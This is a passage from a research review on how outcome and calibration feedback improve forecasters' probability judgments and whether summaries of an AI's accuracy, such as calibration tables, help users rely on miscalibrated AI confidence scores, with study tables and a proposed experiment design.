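Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced overforecasting, the tendency to give events probabilities that are too high. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and feedback on resolution or covariance was not much more effective.

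The improvement came in one step, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiment, but it came between the second and third sessions, after two rounds of feedback instead of one. Sample size may explain the delay. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had answered 200 questions before their first summary, while these forecasters had made only 55 forecasts. If 55 forecasts are spread evenly over the 11 levels from 0% to 100%, each level has five, and the share that come true at 70% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so it would be hard to learn much from the summary.

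Performance feedback also led people to switch from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.73, to one-digit ones, such as 0.7, and those with calibration or resolution feedback used fewer different probabilities. Using fewer probabilities puts more forecasts in each row of a summary, which makes the summary easier to learn from, but it can also make people look better calibrated than they are. Over 55 forecasts, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated person a calibration penalty of about 0.030 if they use 11 evenly spaced levels, but only 0.015 if they use six. This effect can't fully explain the result, because people with resolution feedback also used fewer probabilities but did little better than those with outcomes alone.

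### Forecasting share prices

Onkal and Muradoglu had 68 students forecast 34 Istanbul stocks each week. For each stock, the students divided 100% among six ranges of price change, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first group (19 students) got only closing prices, the second (24) also got the price changes marked beside their forecasts, and the third (25) got both of these plus performance feedback.

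The overall score for a stock is the sum of the squared gaps between the six probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better. A person who gives all six ranges equal probabilities always scores 0.833. The calibration score compares the average probability a student gave each range with the share of stocks that ended up in it. The table gives the median scores, together with those of a forecaster who always gives equal probabilities:

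| Score | Feedback | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Prices only | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| Calibration | Changes beside forecasts | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| Calibration | Performance | 0.078 | 0.365 | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| Calibration | Equal probabilities | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| Overall | Prices only | 0.873 | 1.228 | 0.916 | 0.882 |
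| Overall | Changes beside forecasts | 0.914 | 1.229 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Overall | Performance | 0.887 | 1.194 | 0.907 | 0.818 |
| Overall | Equal probabilities | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

All three groups had better calibration scores in week 4 than in week 1. The evidence of improvement is strong for the group given performance feedback (p = 0.0003) but weak for the group given only prices (p = 0.097), whose result counts as significant only because Onkal and Muradoglu set their threshold at 0.10. In week 4, the groups' calibration did not differ significantly, but their overall scores did (p = 0.043). The groups had not differed significantly on any measure in the first three weeks.

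Even with summaries, the typical student ended up only slightly more accurate than someone who gave every range the same probability. The typical student in each of the other two groups would have done better to give equal probabilities throughout.

Better discrimination explains only part of the advantage in the overall score. In week 4, students with performance feedback gave a range about 3.2 points more probability, on average, when the price ended up in it than when it didn't, compared with 2.3 points for students who saw only prices. Going by the medians, this difference accounts for about 0.014 of the 0.064 gap between the two groups' overall scores. Scatter, the variation in a person's probabilities that is unrelated to what happens, accounts for about 0.05. It was 0.058 with performance feedback and 0.111 with prices only, although this difference was not statistically significant.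 Onkal and Muradoglu attribute more of the advantage to discrimination. If scatter was the main factor, the summaries helped mostly by discouraging people from varying their numbers without good reason, which would fit the simpler probabilities in the football experiment.

### Why did plain outcomes seem to help with shares?

Changes in the market partly explain the results. A forecaster who repeated the previous week's frequencies would have had a calibration score of 0.360 in week 2, 0.377 in week 3 and 0.035 in week 4, so the latest outcomes were a very poor guide for two weeks and then a good one. Students who saw only prices also had a median score of 0.035 in week 4, which they could have achieved by expecting another week like the last.

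A forecaster who learned nothing and assigned equal probabilities every week would also have appeared to improve, because their calibration score would have fallen from 0.079 to 0.057, a drop of 0.022. The median for students who saw only prices fell by a similar amount, 0.026. The drops in the other two groups were about twice as large, so they are harder to attribute to the market.

The task and the measure also made outcomes more useful in the share experiment than in the football one. The calibration score in the share experiment depends only on a student's average probability for each range, so a student can improve it by learning how the market as a whole tends to move, which is easy to see from a list of 34 price changes. For football, Benson and Önkal reported calibration and overforecasting separately, so their calibration measure presumably compared outcomes with forecasts at each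 level of probability. To make that comparison from a list of results, a forecaster would have to look up the probability given to each game, sort the games by probability and count the results at each level.

The students do seem to have learned that large price changes were less likely than they had first thought. Those who saw only prices gave a probability above 60% to a change of more than 5%, up or down, in 44% of their forecasts in week 1 and 19% in week 4. Among those who got performance feedback, the share fell from 41% to 22%, so students didn't need the summaries to learn this.

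Other forecasting experiments suggest that outcomes can teach people about the thing they are forecasting. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004), people gave ranges meant to contain future values of a series with a given probability. They were overconfident at first but improved after feedback, mainly by learning how noisy each series was. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022), people's inflation forecasts were too high. Telling them the actual figures reduced both this bias and their overconfidence, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. An error that is usually in the same direction is easy to spot from outcomes, because most of them show that forecasts should move the same way.

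The evidence is less clear on whether the format of the outcomes mattered. Students who saw price changes beside their forecasts improved on a skill score, while those who saw only prices did not. The score removes the effect of how variable the week's outcomes were. But the first group started worse, at 0.159 against 0.120, and finished no better, at 0.114 against 0.106 (lower is better). The experiment therefore provides little evidence that showing an outcome next to the forecast can replace a summary.

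### Feedback on accuracy versus lessons about the subject

A summary of people's accuracy doesn't teach them anything about the subject they are forecasting, such as football or shares. Stone and Opel compared this kind of feedback with lessons about the subject, using 84 students who knew little about art history. The students saw 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each came from the later of two periods. After 45 minutes of training or an unrelated task, they judged another 100. Each set had equal numbers of easy and hard slides.

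The performance feedback group each received a calibration graph of their first 100 answers and talked it through with an experimenter for a few minutes. The experimenter particularly advised them to avoid extreme probabilities unless they were justified. Another group had a half-hour lecture on the art of the four periods and a short quiz. A control group had no training. Overconfidence in the table is average confidence minus the percentage correct, and a higher discrimination score is better:

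| Training | Slides | Overconfidence, before and after | Discrimination, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Performance feedback | Easy | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art lecture | Hard | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Art lecture | Easy | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| None | Hard | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 0.055 → 0.056 |
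| None | Easy | 4.9 → 2.3 points | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination, while the lecture improved discrimination but didn't reduce overconfidence. Both benefits were statistically clear relative to the control group only on the hard slides, where there was more room for improvement. On the easy slides, the lecture increased overconfidence. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training.

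The lecture raised people's confidence by about the same amount on hard and easy slides. On the hard slides, accuracy rose by 14 points and confidence by 15, so overconfidence barely changed. On the easy slides, accuracy rose by only 7 points but confidence rose by 14. People knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much it helped. Stone and Opel note that the lecture presented the features of each period as fairly absolute rules, which may have made the task seem easier than it was.

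The performance feedback group had mostly stopped using 0% and 100%, which were the most common answers in the other groups and generally the worst calibrated. Most of their judgments were now between 30% and 70%. We can't tell how much of this shift came from the graph and how much from the experimenter's advice. Each probability they gave was only slightly better calibrated than the same probability from the other groups, and their Brier scores did not improve significantly more than the control group's.

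An AI's user can't avoid extreme scores the way the art students did. If the AI says "100%" too often, the user has to learn what "100%" means, and the art students improved largely without learning this.

Even a summary with little detail can reduce overconfidence. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, gave 96 students a general-knowledge quiz and, two days later, 50 questions about a film clip they had watched. Before the film questions, some students read that they had been overconfident on the quiz, some read that people usually are, and others read nothing about confidence. Students who read either message were overconfident by 6 points on average, compared with 17 for those who read neither. The personal message seemed to work better than the general one (2 points against 10), but the evidence for this difference was marginal.

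However, neither message improved calibration scores or resolution. Students lowered their confidence but didn't match it any better to their chances of being right. The message indicated which way to adjust, but not which confidence levels were wrong or by how much. It is surprising that a general warning helped at all, since Perceptronics reported that warnings don't reduce overconfidence.

### Can a summary improve discrimination?

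In *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments*, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) gave participants general-knowledge tests over four weeks. Some participants received a detailed statistical breakdown of their results on the previous week's test. The breakdowns improved resolution but did not improve calibration or reduce overconfidence, which is the opposite of the pattern in most research on summaries.

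Stone and Opel suspect that the improvement in resolution was an artefact. Sharp's participants had to come up with their own answers instead of choosing between two, and the analysis excluded the questions they didn't answer, more than a third of the total, leaving few judgments per person. Feedback may also have made participants more anxious about being evaluated, as Sharp and colleagues suggested, and so encouraged them to use more levels of confidence.

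Using more levels raises the usual discrimination score even if confidence has nothing to do with accuracy. With N answers, a share d of them right, and J levels of confidence, the score that chance alone would produce is on average

d(1 − d) × (J − 1)/N

For someone who gets 20 of 40 questions right, this is 0.0125 with three levels and about 0.044 with eight. That 0.031 increase is nearly as large as the art lecture's effect on the hard slides. Chance differences between levels also add to the calibration penalty, so using more levels could hide a real improvement in calibration. The artefact could explain both of the study's unusual results, but Stone and Opel offer it only as a plausible explanation.

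If they are right, the 1988 study is poor evidence that people can use a summary to work out which of their judgments to trust. The football experiment is also discouraging, because feedback about resolution didn't improve resolution. Stone and Opel point out that a summary of accuracy contains nothing that would help someone predict a particular event.

These experiments also gave people little time to learn. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier training research for using students who may not have been motivated. It also criticises the football and art experiments for brief training with few chances to retest people. The art students took their only test right after the training.

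### Lists of outcomes and immediate outcomes

The football and share experiments gave forecasters outcomes in batches, so they show only that a list of outcomes can be worse than a summary. That finding may not apply to someone who learns the result immediately after each judgment.

Immediate outcomes could be more or less useful than a list of outcomes. They arrive while people still remember how sure they felt and why, but a list lets people look for patterns without remembering earlier results. A student who notices from the list that most of the 34 shares moved by less than 5% has already made a rough summary.

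Experiments with feedback after every judgment have had mixed results. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* provides the largest body of evidence, from two experiments with a total of 518 adults. About half received feedback on every trial of a visual task, and the rest received none. Feedback made people's confidence better calibrated and reduced their bias towards one response. But even after seven days of training, it did not improve their ability to see the visual difference they were judging or to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Stone and Opel found much the same pattern with summaries, so people can apparently learn to adjust their confidence from single outcomes too.

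*The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) found that feedback after each trial of difficult visual tasks improved resolution but had no effect on calibration. In a later experiment, reported in *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (Petrusic and Baranski, 1997), feedback improved calibration when the task was hard overall but worsened it when the task was easy.

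Two experiments on tasks other than perception found no benefit from feedback. In *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, Fischer (1982) asked people to predict the first-year college grades of 40 students from their sex, test scores and school grades. Showing them the outcome after each prediction had no effect. Paying them based on a scoring rule made them much less likely to give very high or very low probabilities, but it didn't bring their forecasts closer to those of a statistical model.

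In *Overconfidence*, Pulford and Colman (1997) read 20 general-knowledge questions to each of 150 students, who wrote an answer and a confidence rating. Half the students heard the correct answer after each question. Those students were underconfident by 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.3 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. On the hard questions, average overconfidence fell from 13 points in the first five questions to about zero in the last ten, with or without feedback. Pulford and Colman think people could tell how badly they were doing. But the same pattern would appear if the later questions misled people less, and 20 outcomes may have been too few for feedback to make a difference.

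Stone and Opel suggest that the effect of outcomes on overconfidence depends on how accurately the outcomes show people how well they are doing, which would explain many of these differences. They cite an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1987) in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who found out how badly they had done were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. But in an experiment by Stankov and Crawford (1997), outcome feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence, presumably because it made people think they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel think their explanation also fits the 1997 visual experiment, because outcomes on a hard task show people that they are doing badly. This explains why feedback didn't help on the easy task, but not why it did harm.

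If this rule is correct, outcomes work by giving people a rough summary, and people first learn how often they are right overall. Similarly, an AI's user would learn that the AI is less accurate than it seems before learning how often its "90%" or "60%" answers are right. A calibration table would then be most useful for correcting individual confidence levels.

### Does it help to hear after every trial?

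*Improving metacognitive ability with practice* (Boundy-Singer, Raj G P and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing timing directly. In the main experiments, people judged which way a visual pattern was tilted and rated their confidence as high or low. They earned more for a correct answer if their confidence was high, but were penalized for a wrong answer given with high confidence. The reward therefore gave them feedback on their confidence as well as their answer.

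One group saw the reward after every trial, another after each block of 50 trials, and a third never saw it. The researchers estimated each person's "meta-uncertainty", which is how unreliable their sense of their own uncertainty is, and measured how it changed over the experiment. More negative numbers mean more learning:

| Reward shown | Median change in meta-uncertainty |
|---|---|
| After every trial | −4.90 |
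| After each block of 50 | −1.19 |
| Never | −0.11 |

People learned more when they saw the reward after every trial, but the evidence is weak. The difference from the block group was borderline (p = 0.05), and the six experiments had only 46 participants in total, or about eight each. Two of the other experiments, which apparently also showed the reward after every trial but used different images, had median changes of −1.19 and −1.20, about the same as the block group. The median change of −4.90 in the group that learned more may therefore be largely due to chance or to the particular task.

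The results also seem to conflict with the finding, in 518 people, that feedback doesn't improve the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Boundy-Singer and colleagues think that the usual measure of this ability can't detect learning over a few hundred trials. In simulations where they knew how much learning had taken place, the correlation between actual learning and measured change was −0.01 for a standard measure and 0.77 for their own method. Their participants also showed no significant improvement on the standard measure.

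The block feedback was much less informative than a calibration table. It showed people how much they had earned over 50 trials, but not how often they had been right when their confidence was high or low. Someone with a disappointing total couldn't tell whether they had been too bold, too cautious or bad at seeing the tilt. The experiment is some evidence that immediate feedback is better than a delayed total, but not that it is better than a summary broken down by confidence.

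## Do summaries of an AI's accuracy help its users?

In experiments, telling people how often an AI is right overall has done little to improve their decisions. Figures that vary from case to case have helped more. None of these experiments gave users a calibration table, so the main reason to expect one to help is still an analogy with forecasters.

Summaries seem to help forecasters largely by correcting how they turn feelings of confidence into numbers, as when people learn to say 75% instead of 90%. An AI's users make a similar conversion when they judge from the score on the screen how likely the answer is to be right, so summaries should be able to correct that too.

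The step from forecasters to users is weaker than the evidence about forecasters themselves, because a user's job is different.

### How a user's job differs from a forecaster's

A forecaster can learn to write 75% instead of 90%, but the AI in the running example keeps displaying "90%", and its user has to adjust that to 70% every time. Stanciu and Fiser's experiment with supposedly human advisers suggests that this is hard, since even with regular summaries, participants on average took an overconfident adviser's scores at face value.

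Users also have no inner sense of how certain the AI is. It is easier for them to read "90%" off the screen and look up the matching row of a table than for a forecaster, who first has to recognize a feeling. But a forecaster can also question the feeling, for instance by listing reasons why the answer might be wrong. A user who doesn't know the subject can't tell which of the AI's "90%" answers are more doubtful than others.

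The biggest difference is that users have to weigh the AI against their own skill. Suppose the overconfident AI with two confidence levels, whose "90%" answers are right 70% of the time and whose "60%" answers are right 30% of the time, answers questions that each have several possible answers. The user is equally accurate on the 90% half and the 60% half of the questions, makes mistakes independently of the AI, and follows the AI whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are. The table shows what the user gains from learning what the scores really mean:

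| User's accuracy alone | Accuracy taking scores at face value | Accuracy after recalibrating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 65% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Learning an AI's true accuracy changes a user's decision only when the user's own accuracy lies between the AI's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A user who is right 65% of the time already follows the AI's "90%" answers and ignores its "60%" ones, so they gain nothing from learning that the true figures are 70% and 30%. By contrast, a forecaster who corrects a number gets a better expected score on every forecast that uses it. A user could therefore learn as much from a good summary as a forecaster does, but benefit less.

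### Telling users that an AI is miscalibrated

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people make better use of a miscalibrated AI when they know it is miscalibrated. Participants chose whether a photo came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then chose again. People working alone got 65% of the photos right on average. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos, participants answered questions about the AI, then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

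In the first experiment, 126 people got no help in judging the AI. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one described its confidence correctly, and most thought it was about right. The second experiment, with another 126 people, added support to the practice phase. Participants first read a statement that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each photo they learned whether their own final answer was correct, and at the end they saw the AI's accuracy and their own. This time 76% and 74% described the miscalibrated AIs correctly, but their decisions were no better:

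| AI's average confidence | Support | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | No | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | Yes | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 46% | 8.0 points |

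Since all three AIs were equally accurate, people who fully corrected for the bias should have followed them about equally often. Without support, people followed the overconfident AI 13 percentage points more often than the well-calibrated one. With support, they followed it 13 points less often, an overcorrection about as large as the original bias. They followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

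The wording of the statement may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, whereas the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have interpreted the AI's average confidence of 80% as 60% accuracy, which is below the 65% people achieved alone. But the statement about the underconfident AI used a similar example, an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Taken literally, that example should have led people to follow the AI too often, yet they followed it 14 points less often than the well-calibrated one.

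Many participants seem to have taken "miscalibrated" to mean "bad", whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. Their trust in the predictions fell with both miscalibrated AIs, although the predictions were just as accurate as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The experiments can't separate the effects of the statement, the feedback on each photo and the accuracy total, because the supported participants got all three. They also can't rule out differences between the two groups of people, since Li and colleagues ran the supported and unsupported versions as separate experiments. In the well-calibrated condition, supported participants also got feedback on each photo and a total, but neither their trust nor their behaviour changed significantly. This suggests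 that the statement was the main source of the distrust.

The statement probably also explains why so many people described the AI correctly, since it gave them the answer. They could hardly have learned it from ten photos, because chance alone typically shifts the AI's share of correct answers in ten cases by more than the 10-point bias they were supposed to detect. The feedback on each photo was also incomplete, because with three cities to choose from, someone who rejected the AI's answer and was wrong couldn't tell whether the AI had been right.

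This is a poor test of a calibration table, which would have shown how large the correction should be, but a better test of a warning label. The result resembles the experts' overcorrection in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up.

### Comparing the aid's record with one's own

The two experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) focused on how a decision aid compares with its user. Participants judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and barely better than chance on hard ones. They could press a key to see, after a one-second wait, the recommendation of an aid that was right 70% of the time on both kinds of display. The instructions stated the 70% figure. The best strategy was to use the aid on every hard display and never on an easy one.

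The first of these experiments (Experiment 2 in the paper) had 162 participants and six test blocks of 80 displays. Participants got no feedback on individual answers during the test. After each block, half of them saw a summary of their own accuracy on easy and hard displays and how often they had used the aid. Separately, half had practised on hard displays beforehand, with feedback after every answer, while the others had practised only on easy ones.

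Overall, the summaries had no effect on how often people used the aid. Their effect seemed to depend on training:

| Practice | Use of the aid with summaries | Use of the aid without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard displays | 27% | 21% |
| Easy displays only | 15% | 24% |

These figures average over easy and hard displays, so the ideal is 50%. The 6-point increase in the first row could easily be chance, while the 9-point decrease in the second is statistically clearer. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who were new to the hard displays used the summaries to track their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the aid. Each block had only 40 hard displays, so a person's accuracy on them would vary by about 8 points by chance alone, and some people will have seen progress that wasn't real.

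The summaries may also have led participants to underestimate how much the aid helped, because their scores on hard displays presumably included the ones where they had used it. Participants averaged 61% on hard displays overall, but 59% when they decided alone and 67% when they asked for help.

Practice on hard displays had a clearer effect. People who had this practice used the aid on 40% of the hard displays in the test, compared with 30% for the others. Both groups used it on 8% of the easy ones. This suggests that people use an aid more once they have seen how badly they do without it. It doesn't show which kind of feedback works better, because the practice included both feedback after every answer and a summary at the end.

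In Experiment 3, all 65 participants got summaries that also showed the aid's accuracy, which was about 70% on both kinds of display. Half of them also got a written hint that the best strategy was to use the aid on the hard displays, and learned after each block how much better they would have done by following it. They used the aid on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for the group without the hint, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on hard displays was 65% with the hint and 63% without it. But the group with the hint exceeded 65% accuracy on hard displays in more of the six blocks (4.2 on average, compared with 3.3), so the hint may have helped some people settle on a good strategy sooner.

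Everyone in Experiment 3 got summaries, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. A rough comparison with Experiment 2 suggests they did little to increase use of the aid. In Experiment 3, people without the hint used the aid on 29% of all displays, compared with 27% for people in Experiment 2 who had the same practice and saw only their own accuracy. The two experiments also paid people differently, so even this small difference may not be due to the summaries.

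In their 2002 review, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce distinguish appraisal errors, in which people misjudge how good their options are, from action errors, in which they knowingly choose the worse option. A summary of an AI's accuracy can correct an appraisal error, but not an action error made because someone would rather practise, enjoys the challenge or dislikes deferring to a machine. Liang and colleagues suspect that some of their participants wanted to get better at the hard displays themselves.

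Others may not have believed the figures. Participants in the hint group asked for the aid's recommendation on 17% of the easy displays, where they hardly needed it. Liang and colleagues suggest that they were checking the aid on cases where they already knew the answer. If so, they were getting trial-by-trial feedback in an experiment that offered only summaries. At a rate of 17%, the average participant would have made about 41 checks, enough to estimate the aid's accuracy to within about 7 points.

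Showing people single outcomes doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1986) in which people had a simple rule, right 70% of the time, for guessing from report cards which students had made the honours roll. Most people departed from the rule, more so when they got feedback, and scored worse than the rule would have.

### A chart of past results

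In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested a summary that put the AI's record next to the user's. They asked 108 people to choose which of two meals was better for someone with diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants chose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and chose a third time with one of six kinds of additional help. One group of 18 saw a chart of how often they and the AI had each been right so far. Another 18 saw the AI's confidence in its current suggestion next to an estimate of how likely they were to choose correctly.

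The abstract lists the chart among the features that significantly improved accuracy, but the results give a p-value of 0.092, above the study's threshold of 0.05. The chart also didn't make people better at following the AI when it was right and overriding it when it was wrong. If anything, they got slightly worse. The confidence figures significantly improved both accuracy (p = 0.004) and people's ability to judge when to rely on the AI.

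These results don't show that the chart was useless, or that confidence scores work better. Chen and colleagues chose groups of 18 to detect large effects, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also compared people's choices with each kind of help to the same people's earlier choices, and a statistically significant result for one kind but not the other is not evidence that the two differ.

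Over all 2,160 decisions in the experiment, the AI was right 77.5% of the time. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and 68% after seeing its suggestion, so most would have done better by always following it. But a difference of that size takes many decisions to show clearly. After ten meals, a typical chart would have shown about eight correct answers for the AI and six or seven for the user, and many charts would have shown them tied or the user ahead by chance.

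The chart showed only totals, with no breakdown by confidence or type of meal, so participants couldn't have used it to tell which suggestions to reject, even if it had been based on thousands of meals. One participant wrote that the chart gave them a visual "faith" in the AI, which suggests that the totals affected their overall trust in it.

### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases?

A larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), shows what difference a breakdown makes. In it, 272 people used details such as age, job and education to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. They made ten practice predictions and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Since there were only two possible answers, this also told them whether the AI had been right. The AI was 80% accurate,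 and the information participants received about it varied.

One group saw only the AI's predictions. A second also read at the start that the AI was right 80% of the time. A third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. A fourth saw, with each prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and how often it had been right about similar people. A fifth worked without AI. To calculate the accuracy for similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a separate decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into categories, and the screen displayed the AI's accuracy for the relevant category.

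The table gives average scores and the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to those who saw only its predictions. The last two columns cover cases where the AI was wrong. In about half of these, the confidence and similar-case figures were misleadingly high, and in the rest they were low enough to serve as a warning.

| Information about the AI | Average score | Odds of following it when right | When wrong, figures high | When wrong, figures low |
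|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Predictions only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Right 80% of the time" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Confidence in each prediction | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Telling people the AI was 80% accurate raised their odds of following it by about a third whether its prediction was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions were not statistically clear. In Li and Steyvers's terms, the statement raised baseline trust. The figures that varied from case to case changed which predictions people followed. Only the two groups that saw these figures did significantly better than people without AI, and only they scored above the AI's 80%.

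All the groups with an AI saw the outcome of each trial, so comparing them shows what summary information adds to trial-by-trial feedback. Showing the AI's overall accuracy added 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. It may have added so little because people already had this information from practice, when they saw the AI get exactly eight of ten predictions right.

The best evidence that a summary can help an AI's users comes from showing them its accuracy on similar cases. This is a summary because it pools the AI's record over a group of people, though it groups cases by their features rather than by the AI's confidence, as a calibration table does. But showing this accuracy did no better than showing confidence scores alone, and no participants saw both. Users of a badly calibrated AI would need both to connect the "90%" on the screen with how often such answers are right.

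Both kinds of figure also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, if the figures were misleadingly high. Learning the outcome of every decision didn't prevent this, but only about four of the 40 cases were like this, so participants had little chance to discover the pattern.

The study has some limits as a test of aggregate feedback. Participants read the 80% figure once, at the start, instead of getting periodic reports on the cases they had worked on. Behzad and colleagues also separately recruited the group that worked without AI, so only the comparisons among the other four groups are randomized.

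### How to test lists against tables

Research on automated aids long predates today's AI systems. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, addressed why operators both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much. The review by Beck and colleagues lists performance feedback, the aid's reliability and the operator's self-confidence among the influences on whether operators use an aid. But no experiment with an automated aid appears to have varied only whether operators received feedback trial by trial or in aggregate.

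Such an experiment is not hard to design. It would randomly assign people to four groups, all working with the same AI on the same 200 cases in five blocks of 40:

| | After every case | After each block of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Single outcomes | The latest confidence score and whether the AI was right | A list of the 40 scores and whether the AI was right each time |
| Summary | A calibration table, updated with the latest case | A calibration table covering all cases so far |

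Comparing the rows would show the effect of how fine-grained the feedback is, and comparing the columns the effect of its timing. Each person in one group should have a counterpart in every other group who sees the same cases in the same order, so that no group gets a luckier run of outcomes. A final set of cases without feedback would show what everyone had learned.

The experiment should include an underconfident AI as well as an overconfident one because, as Li and colleagues' results show, people who merely distrust an overconfident AI can look as if they have learned to correct its scores. Suppose participants are right 80% of the time on their own. One AI has a confidence score of 90% but is right 70% of the time, so people who learn what its scores mean should stop following those answers. The other has a score of 70% but is right 90% of the time, so they should start following its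 answers. Someone who had only become more suspicious would make the right choice with the first AI and the wrong one with the second.

Participants should also estimate how likely the AI is to be right, separately from deciding whether to follow it. If the tables improved these estimates but not the decisions, the remaining problem would be action errors, which a clearer table probably wouldn't fix.

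The experiment would need many more people than most of the studies so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups whose estimates have a standard deviation σ, it needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ/d)²

people in each group. If people's readings of "90%" vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point advantage for tables takes about 256 people per group, or about 1,000 for each AI. With 18 people per group, the difference would have to be about 19 points, nearly as large as the whole gap between the 90% that the AI states and the 70% that it delivers.

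## How do delayed and noisy outcomes slow learning?

In an experiment like the one proposed above, all participants would get accurate feedback within minutes. At work, users often wait days to find out whether an AI was right, and some of the feedback they get is wrong.

### What a delay costs

For an ideal learner, delay only postpones the evidence. A user who handles 20 cases a day and waits five days for each outcome makes the first 100 decisions without feedback. After that, outcomes arrive at the normal rate, but each is for a case handled 100 cases earlier.

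In the running example, if one case in five has a 90% score, those 100 cases include 20 with that score. An ideal learner needs about 20 outcomes to tell 70% accuracy from 90%, so the wait doubles the learning time from five working days to ten. A user who is right 80% of the time alone would make about two extra mistakes by following 20 more "90%" answers that are right only 70% of the time. The user makes these extra mistakes once if the AI never changes, and again after every update that changes what its scores mean.

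Delay can also mislead when users learn of errors sooner than successes. Suppose a user discovers a wrong answer the same day but can confirm a right one only after five days without trouble. After ten days, the AI has given 40 answers at 90% confidence, 28 of them right. The user knows about all 12 errors but only 14 of the successes, so the AI appears right in 14 of 26 cases, or 54%. Counting only cases at least five days old gives the correct figure of 70%. That rule can be built into a calibration table, but someone keeping a mental tally probably won't apply it.

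Users may also forget what score the AI gave by the time an outcome arrives. If a user of the overconfident AI with two confidence levels forgets half the scores and guesses which level each of those cases belonged to, the 90% answers will seem to be right 60% of the time instead of 70%, and the 60% answers 40% instead of 30%. The user's impression of the AI's overall accuracy is still correct, but the apparent difference between the two levels has halved. A summary that matches each outcome to its original score avoids this problem, and so does a list that shows both.

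### Which kinds of learning suffer?

Most experiments on delayed feedback use delays of seconds and ask people to sort pictures into categories. In a rule-based task, people can put the rule into words, such as "thick stripes belong in A". In an information-integration task, they have to combine two features, such as the thickness and tilt of the stripes, in a way that is hard to describe. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, found that delay did not affect accuracy in the rule-based task but reduced it in the information-integration task, where more people relied on simple rules that didn't fit. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* reports that immediate feedback in that experiment came after half a second and delayed feedback after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds,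 and that people with the long delays showed no sign of learning the information-integration task.

One explanation is that people have two learning systems. One tests rules that people can state and keep in mind while they wait. The other gradually links what a person saw to how they responded, and needs a reward signal to reach the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, within a few seconds.

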